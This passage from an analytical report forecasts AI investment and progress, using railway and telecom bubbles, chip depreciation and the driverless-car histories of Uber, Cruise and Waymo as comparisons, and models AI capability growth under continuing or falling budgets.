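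Morck's historical examples are mostly technologies that worked, so they make bubbles look more useful than they are. A bubble probably helps most when it funds something that already works and will last long enough for demand to catch up. It may help much less in a field that lacks a crucial idea, as AI did in the 1980s, though it can still fund research that becomes useful later.

### How quickly AI chips lose value

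AI chips don't last as long as railway track or fibre. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year, a dollar will buy 1.49⁵, or about 7.3, times as much performance after five years. New chips costing about $14 could then replace chips that cost $100 today. Fibre avoided this problem because its owners could upgrade it by changing the equipment at each end, but chip owners can't upgrade a finished chip this way.

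Idle time therefore costs a chip's owner a much larger share of lifetime earnings than it costs a railway's owner. Suppose a chip could earn $100 in its first year, and the price of computing then falls in line with the cost of new chips. The chip would earn $67 in its second year, $45 in its third and about $304 over an unlimited life. If a crash left it idle for its first two years, its owner would lose $167, or 55% of its lifetime earnings. A railway with a steady income for 50 years would lose only 4% from two idle years.

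So far, scarcity has prevented this decline. The rental price of an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose by about half between January and August 2026. An accountant who used the 1.49× rate alone would have undervalued these chips. But the price could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand.

If rental prices crashed, most owners would probably still keep their chips running. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 9 cents an hour. If the rental price fell by six-sevenths, from August's level of about $3 an hour to about 43 cents, the income would still cover the electricity. It would not cover the chip's purchase price, so the owner could go bankrupt and someone else could take over the chip and keep running it. A crash could therefore make AI cheaper to use for a few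 years, as the telecoms crash did for data. A shortage of electricity could shorten this period, because owners might replace old chips with ones that do more computation per watt.

Buildings and power connections should last longer than the computing hardware. They account for about $14 billion of the typical $44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site. If the hardware kept 14% of its value after five years and everything else kept all of it, the site would be worth about $18 billion, or 41% of its cost. This estimate is probably optimistic, because future chips may need different cooling and wiring. But a site with a grid connection could become more valuable if the wait for new connections stays long.

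### Which lessons still apply

The railway figures give forecasters a reason to trust recent commitments less than older ones. A forecaster could reasonably give more weight to sites already under construction than to capacity that a supplier promised at the height of the boom. However, many of the contracts behind Anthropic's $895 billion in computing commitments are non-cancellable, so it would be a mistake to assume that only 49% of those commitments will turn into working data centres, as happened with the track that Parliament approved in 1846.

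Construction can also continue long after investors lose confidence. Railway companies spent £13.1 million in 1850, the same as in 1845, because finishing a half-built line for a small return was better than abandoning it. AI firms would face a similar choice over a half-built data centre, but they could leave out the chips, which are most of the cost. AI spending could therefore fall faster than railway spending did.

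Telecoms would be a closer comparison if many AI chips stood idle, but developers currently have more demand than they can serve. A forecaster should watch rental prices and the share of installed chips in use, and treat claims about future demand with suspicion. More efficient methods could also create a surplus of chips, just as sending more colours of light through each fibre helped create a surplus of cable.

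The 1980s AI boom is a poor guide to AI as a whole today, because larger training runs have improved general capability for years. But progress on a particular skill could still stall because no one has found a method that works. The best warning sign would be a skill that hardly improves over several generations of models despite heavy spending on it. Forecasters should then stop assuming that the next increase in funding will improve that skill.

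## Testing the whole method on driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a closer test than railways or fibre because they are an AI technology and investment in them took off more than a decade ago. Their use and the harm they cause are also easier to measure than those of chatbots. Miles driven are a measure of how much people use them, and since 2021 US companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Several firms also spent heavily at about the same time and had very different results.

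### The money and the promised dates

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* counted nearly $80 billion in more than 160 deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017. The researchers took the amounts from press reports, company filings and a venture capital database. They thought the true total was much higher, because many companies don't disclose what they spend on driverless cars.

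Most of that $80 billion did not go into developing driverless cars. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) points out that more than half came from one deal, the chipmaker Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of NXP, the largest supplier of chips to the car industry. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in 2018. The next largest deal was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and that money went to Mobileye's shareholders. Without these two deals, 24/7 Wall St.'s total of $76 billion falls to about $14 billion.

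Brookings expected investment in 2018 to be well over $80 billion. Plunkett Research's *Self-Driving, Autonomous Cars Receive Massive Investments in Research and Development Worldwide* puts total investment by 2025 at only about $100 billion. The two figures may cover different deals, but the Brookings forecast was almost certainly far too high.

Forecasts of when the cars would arrive were also optimistic. In *Moving forward*, West (2016) expected driverless cars to enter the market by 2021. The newsletter ARPU reports the Ford and Tesla predictions listed in the table. Autofile (2018) reports Uber's goal, and Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) reports the target that General Motors (GM) set for its subsidiary Cruise.

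| Prediction or target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford's chief executive, 2015: driverless cars on the road in five years | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford wrote down $2.7 billion |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself across the US by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| West, 2016: driverless cars on the market by 2021 | Waymo opened a public service in Phoenix in 2020 |
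| Uber: a driverless service by the end of 2018 | Uber's unit never opened one |
| GM: $1 billion a year in revenue from Cruise by 2025 | Cruise earned less than $500 million in total before GM stopped funding its robotaxis |

West's forecast was literally correct, but anyone who took it to mean that driverless cars would soon be common was badly wrong. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the US. By June 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Alvarez 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). That is about 208 million miles a year, or roughly 0.007% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive.

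### Uber and the Tempe death

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015. The following year it bought Otto, a start-up working on driverless trucks, for $680 million, according to Everything-PR's *Uber's Self-Driving Arc* (2017). By March 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 staff. But its cars were struggling to go 13 miles in Arizona before a safety driver had to intervene, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). In California, Cruise's cars went 1,250 miles between interventions and Waymo's went 5,600. The roads and the definitions of an intervention differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 100 to 400 times.

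On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second to let the human operator take over. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

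The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

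Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one about five months before the crash. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. This is the closest thing to evidence of commercial pressure in the official findings, since Uber gave up a safeguard in exchange for faster testing. But the NTSB did not list pressure from investors or executives among the causes. Its chairman said Uber's unit "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

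Press reports went further, relying on leaked documents and anonymous sources. Autofile, citing the New York Times, reports that the team was under mounting pressure to meet the 2018 launch goal and impress top executives. Boing Boing (2018), citing the same account, reports that Uber's new chief executive had considered closing the unit and that the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without any interventions. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that warned managers about frequent accidents. These allegations are plausible, and the behaviour they describe resembles that of mines when metal prices rise, but the NTSB's findings do not confirm them.

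Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed with two operators in each car, a top speed of 25 miles an hour and a separate safety department. In December 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles, in a deal that Everything-PR puts at $4 billion. Uber kept the unit for almost three years after the crash, so the crash alone probably didn't end the funding.

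### Cruise and the San Francisco crash

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million. Accounts differ on how much it spent afterwards. Michigan Public reports that GM invested $2.4 billion in Cruise, while Shepardson and Eckert, in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, put the investment at more than $10 billion. The larger figure seems a better measure of the project's cost, because Cruise's operating losses also came to more than $10 billion.

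Cruise used this money to build a working robotaxi service, which at its height ran in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*).

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said one reason was that Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

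Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found, in a report Cruise published, that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

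According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation. Its written report had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.

Neither account establishes that commercial pressure caused the crash or the false report. GM's revenue target gave Cruise a reason to expand quickly, but Quinn Emanuel did not list it among the causes. The law firm was also poorly placed to judge GM's influence. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that GM was also a client of the firm and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The one exchange with GM that the report describes counts in GM's favour, because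 GM urged Cruise to mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA.

GM cut Cruise's budget after the crash and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash probably contributed, since it took Cruise's cars off the road while Waymo was expanding.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's funding is the hardest of the three to measure, because much of it came from Alphabet's other businesses. PatentPC puts Waymo's outside funding at more than $5.5 billion, but that figure is probably out of date. Alphabet's wealth let Waymo continue through years of little revenue, although GM was also rich and gave up.

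Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first and then very fast. Waymo opened its first public driverless service in 2020, but The Verge Today reports that by December 2023 it had published data on only 7.1 million driverless miles. That total reached 22.2 million by June 2024 and 271 million by June 2026. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

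Waymo compared its crashes over those 271 million miles with the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same five areas. It found 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes where about 1,026 were expected (841 ÷ 0.82), or 0.68 per million miles instead of 3.8. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

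The result depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. In an earlier company study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues combined police crash records with official estimates of miles driven, and matched them to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo also applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%.

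Waymo also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That reduction is less certain, because it implies only about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

The company made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It left out minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS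 study finds* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The institute's comparison has weaknesses too. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so easier roads may explain part of the difference. The benefit varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

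Crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Recorded incidents with language models have followed the same pattern. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes that California had recorded so far in 2026. This doesn't show that Waymo is more dangerous than its rivals, because Waymo drives much more and other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage.

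### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so no one could have used it to foresee the company's problems on freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo started driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, stopped it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states.

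Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, each covered 4,488 vehicles. The first dealt with closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered in 11 incidents since the start of October. Waymo was still working on a fix. The second followed a collision in which a car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer and drove on. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already finished the fix for the second recall.

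None of the freeway incidents injured anyone, so a forecaster who tracked only injury crashes would have seen no reason to expect a ban. Counts of injury crashes also leave out harm without a collision. For example, The Verge Today reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

### How a forecaster would have done in 2018

A forecaster in early 2018 who followed the method carefully would have started well. Counting only development spending would have cut the headline figure for investment by about four fifths. The forecaster could not have ranked the firms by budget, because Uber and Alphabet did not publish full figures for their driverless projects.

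The next step, estimating capability from investment, would have been much harder. Money reliably bought cars, staff and test miles. By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, and its fleet had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software did not allow for such crossings. Test miles were therefore a poor substitute for directly testing what the cars could do.

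The distance between interventions would have correctly ranked the three firms by how widely they later deployed, with Waymo first, Cruise second and Uber last. With only three firms, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

The same measure would not have reliably predicted the launch date. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, which is 47 times the 5,600 miles between Waymo's interventions. The distance between interventions would have reached 265,000 miles in late 2023 if it had doubled every year, or in 2027 if it had grown by half every year. Waymo opened its service earlier, in 2020, presumably because most interventions were not preventing an injury.

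The deployment forecast would probably have been the least accurate. *Will self-driving cars be as transformative as smartphones?* (Cockrell, 2018) cites a McKinsey projection that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 would be fully autonomous. Compared with that, a forecast that driverless cars would cover 1% of US miles by 2026 would have seemed cautious. But 1% is about 30 billion miles a year, over 140 times what Waymo was driving. If the forecaster also assumed that driverless cars would crash as often as people do, the forecast of injury crashes would have been about 800 times too high, mostly because of the error in deployment.

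The method would also have missed how harm affects deployment and funding, because it only works forward from investment to harm. One crash stopped Uber's testing for nine months, and Cruise lost its permits after another. A forecaster could have allowed for this by giving each firm a yearly chance of a long suspension. At 10% a year, a firm would have a 43% chance of avoiding one for eight years (0.9⁸).

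### What does not carry over to language models

Driverless cars would be a misleading guide to how fast people adopt chatbots. Waymo needs vehicles, local preparation and official permission to expand, while a developer can offer a new language model in many countries on the day it is released. A chatbot that makes mistakes can also still be useful if people check its answers, whereas a robotaxi has little commercial value until it can drive without anyone ready to take over.

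The safety record of driverless cars applies even less to language models. A crash happens at a known place and usually leaves a damaged car, so investigators can tell which company was involved, but this is often impossible when a language model causes harm. A single car can also hurt only a few people, so Waymo's low injury rate is no evidence about the chance that a model able to attack computer systems will cause a catastrophe.

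The comparison is closer for AI agents that do important work without supervision. Like a driverless car, such an agent has to handle rare situations before its owner can safely stop watching it. A hospital may therefore take years to expand an agent's drug prescribing from one narrow use to many, even if the model already does well on medical benchmarks.

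## Forecasting with investment that continues and investment that falls

In early December 2026, investors are selling AI shares while the companies that build data centres plan to spend more than ever. A forecaster therefore needs one set of forecasts in case investment keeps growing, another in case it falls, and a rough estimate of how likely a fall is.

### The market in December 2026

AI shares began to slide soon after the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October. By 25 November an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Prices then partly recovered, but Nvidia and its rival AMD each fell by about 8% before midday on 4 December, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026).

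Doubts about AI are only one cause. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) also cites the first US interest rate rise since 2023, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, and midterm elections that made rules against data centres more likely. Higher interest rates lower share prices even if nobody changes their mind about AI. For example, a $100 profit expected in ten years is worth $46 today if investors require an annual return of 8%. Raising the required return to 9% reduces that value to $42, a fall of about 9%.

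*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta told investors they would spend in 2026. The total rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Forecasts for the four companies total $1.04 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* (2026).

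The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own businesses. Over the past year, the four had $62 billion of cash left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS Intelligence found that among the five largest spenders, which include Oracle, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending from operating cash. Those five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). In June, Alphabet announced that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares (Los Angeles Times, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026).

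### From falling shares to falling spending

A fall in share prices doesn't take back money a company has already raised. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November and that they were trading well below that within days. Anthropic still has the roughly $81 billion the offering raised. The lower price matters only if it sells more shares. To raise another $20 billion, it would have to sell 271 million shares at the low of $73.85, compared with 241 million at $83.

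Two earlier falls in share prices in 2026 did not lead to less spending. In February the largest technology companies, which planned to spend about $660 billion on AI that year, lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a week (Anews' *Major US tech shares see over $1 trillion wiped off this week* (2026)). Shares fell again in June, and the spending plans were higher still by October. Share prices can even fall when planned spending rises. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July the day after it raised its spending plan, so a forecaster who treated that fall as a sign of less computing power would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

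The hyperscalers could also keep spending if lenders refused to lend to them. In the latest quarter, the five companies' operations produced $198.6 billion, or 86% of their capital expenditure. Bank of America's highest estimate of hyperscaler spending in 2027 is $1,163 billion, with a cash shortfall of $163 billion. Without outside money or reserves, they would have to cut that spending by 14%, to about $1 trillion, still far more than in 2026.

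This estimate is too optimistic for two reasons. Amazon can't use Microsoft's spare cash, so the companies with shortfalls would have to cut by more than 14%. And some of the hyperscalers' cash comes from AI developers that rent their data centres with investors' money. If those developers ran short of funds, the hyperscalers' income would fall too.

Smaller companies are much more exposed. CoreWeave is the best-known "neocloud", a firm that borrows heavily to build AI data centres and then rents them out. By late November its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%. At that rate, a $40 billion data centre would cost $7.2 billion a year in interest, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion for the entire yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. CoreWeave said it would not sell ordinary bonds at such yields and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. One CoreWeave financing of $3.1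 billion yielded 8.36%, up from 7.62%. Lenders will still finance a data centre if they trust the customer, so neoclouds without such customers will probably have to stop building first.

OpenAI looks the most vulnerable of the frontier developers, because it still depends on private investors and has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell 14% in a day in November, partly because investors feared that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

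Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to finance. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of lost confidence. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

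In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. That is a much weaker prediction than a fall in hyperscalers' total spending. If Microsoft cut its $170 billion plan by a fifth and the others changed nothing, the four companies' combined spending would drop by only about 5%.

### How wrong earlier forecasts were

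Forecasts of AI spending have been far too low. A Barron's analysis in Mint (2026) compared analysts' first estimates of capital expenditure for the 2027 financial year with their August 2026 estimates.

| Company | Upward revision |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |
| Average | 183% |

On average, the newer estimates were 2.8 times the first ones, a revision of 180%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The recent revisions show how much opinion has changed, not how wrong the first estimates were, because the companies have yet to spend the money. If 2027 turns out badly, some of the first estimates may look more accurate than they do now.

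All five errors were in the same direction, so adding the companies together would not have cancelled them out. Forecasts for the year ahead have been more accurate. The four companies' January plans for 2026 were about 12% below the midpoint of their October range. A margin of 15% either way therefore seems reasonable for capital expenditure one year ahead, and a factor of two or three for several years ahead.

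Forecasters should apply that factor in both directions. Analysts revised their estimates upwards during a boom, so a forecaster who adds 183% to the next estimate assumes that the boom will continue. Forecasts can also be much too high, as they were for investment in driverless cars and demand for fibre.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a forecast about capability that failed for a different reason. It looked at how often AI-written programs pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected a pass rate of about 80% for a $1 billion model and 90% for a $1 trillion model, and described this as sharply diminishing returns.

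Part of the apparent slowdown comes from using percentages. On the log-odds scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the step from $10 million to $100 million adds 0.48, and each later tenfold increase adds a little under 0.3. Returns still diminish on this scale, but much less sharply. Going from 80% to 90% also halves the failures, which could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the programs.

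The larger problem with CSET's projection was that it held methods fixed. When CSET published its projected pass rates of 80% and 90%, the record rates were already higher because people had found better ways to use existing models. CSET acknowledged this and concluded that ingenuity could outperform large-scale investment, but its figures were already too low as a forecast of what AI would achieve.

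CSET also saw early signs that growth in the training compute of the largest models was slowing, but Epoch AI still measured growth of 5× a year in November 2026. The compute used by the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who had expected both investment and capability to level off would have failed to predict most of the progress that followed.

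Even people who expected rapid progress have underestimated it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts from its members' models of AI progress. The most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that, in November, AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that the speedup is at least that large. A surprise of this size is a good reason to widen the range of a forecast, although a single one doesn't show that the forecaster is badly calibrated.

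Other forecasts were too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the "AI 2027" scenario with internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results implied. The same scenario was therefore too slow on one measure and too fast on another, so a forecast should name the measure it should be judged by.

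### Two years with and without growing budgets

Two cases show how investment affects training runs. Suppose a new model scores 50% on a benchmark today. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, a model two years from now will use 25 times as much. If developers instead spend no more on each run than they do today, better chips will still increase the compute each dollar buys by 1.49× a year, so compute will grow by 1.49², or about 2.2 times.

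Under the MIT regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The first case adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 25, or 1.10, and raises the score to about 75%. The second case adds 0.27 and raises the score to about 57%. With the lower coefficient of 0.47 for large models, the scores are 66% and 54%.

These results don't account for improvements in methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies two rates from the lower part of that range, on the assumption that spending doesn't affect them.

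| Yearly gain from better methods | Score after two years, budgets growing | Score after two years, budgets flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 57% |
| 3× | 87% | 74% |
| 6× | 91% | 82% |

With methods improving 3× a year, a model on a flat budget does almost as well as one that gets 25 times the compute and no new methods. Doubling the rate to 6× recovers more than half of what the flat budget lost. Uncertainty about methods therefore matters nearly as much to a forecast as whether investment continues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware, spending and methods into growth of about 10× a year in "effective compute", and describes this estimate as conservative. The first row that combines a growing budget with 3× methods already implies 15× a year.

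Using 25 times the compute adds about 14 ECI points, while using 2.2 times adds 3 or 4. If budgets stayed flat and methods kept improving at the same pace, the frontier would gain 16 to 18 points in two years instead of 28. It would reach the 28-point gain nine or ten months late.

A developer could protect its largest run even if its total budget fell. Suppose it spends 10% of its research computing on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. If it halves the total and raises that share to 40%, it can spend twice as much on final runs, but its spending on everything else, mainly experiments, drops by two thirds. Its next model might look fine and the one after that might disappoint, so one strong release wouldn't prove that a funding cut did no damage.

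A fall in funding now would probably have its full effect on models only in 2029. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so most of the capacity for training in 2027 and 2028 is already running or under construction. Some of the effect could come earlier if owners left half-built sites without chips.

### What slower computing growth does to progress

Methods probably improve more slowly when budgets are flat than when they grow, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecast of METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

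Their model has two parts. Task length depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods. Methods improve through experiments, but each improvement makes the next harder to find, so experimental computing has to keep growing for methods to improve at a steady rate. After a short adjustment,

growth of task length = c × growth of research and training compute

where c is a constant. If growth in compute halves, growth in task length halves too.

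According to the appendix, doubling training compute with methods fixed lengthens the tasks AI can complete by about 37% (2^0.454). The indirect effect could raise that to about 85%, if the extra experiments also improve methods at the rate estimated for OpenAI. On a flat budget, with compute growing 2.2-fold in two years, the combined effect would roughly double task length, compared with about an elevenfold increase on the old trend.

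Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same while compute changes. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. These results are not conclusive, because they cover only two families and most of the task lengths were inferred from other benchmarks.

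They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in the press in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

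*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a less pessimistic assumption:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

Quadrupling compute doubles the pace of progress, and halving it cuts the pace by only 29%. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at today's pace or faster, because research productivity rises with capability. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, growth in task length would gradually fade. The two models differ on whether steady progress needs a large amount of compute or a constantly growing amount. Existing data provide little basis for choosing between them, because compute has grown quickly for as long as anyone has measured progress.

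Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new methods work only in sufficiently large training runs. If developers stopped making their runs larger, capability would eventually stop rising even if the methods kept improving. But a long shortage might also lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat and more work on methods to make up part of the loss. METR also expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research once agents could handle tasks of tens of hours. This automation of research is the main reason to doubt the long delays. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only input to better methods. When they add human researchers, halving compute growth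 still lowers growth in task length by about 45%. But their model rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could improve methods faster and faster without more compute.

Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations produce dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, mostly without assuming any further acceleration.

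Their strongest evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam's data from real work inside OpenAI are a reason for a lower estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming a problem at the top of the range.

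If developers are on course to build such a system in 2027, a fall in funding that starts now will probably come too late to stop them, because they would train and run it mostly on computing capacity they already have or will soon receive. A fall could still slow progress afterwards, because running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of inference capacity, and a developer short of money might have to rent that capacity to customers instead. If AI research turns out to need steadily more computing power, the delays Whitfill and colleagues calculated become much more plausible for the 2030s.

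### What a fall would do to deployment and risk

AI computing power would keep growing for some time even if spending on chips stopped growing. Sales have recently grown 2.5× a year, so all the chips sold so far amount to only about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. Two more years of the same spending, on chips that improve 1.49× a year, would add 2.8 times today's total computing power. The total would then be 3.8 times today's, compared with 6.3 times if sales kept growing on trend. If spending halved immediately, the total would still reach 2.4 times today's. This calculation ignores chips that wear out, but most chips are too new for that to matter much within two years.

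A fall in investment would therefore slow the growth of deployment without reversing it, as long as customers kept paying. So far they seem willing to. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But they answered before the autumn sell-off, and they were not describing what they would do in a recession.

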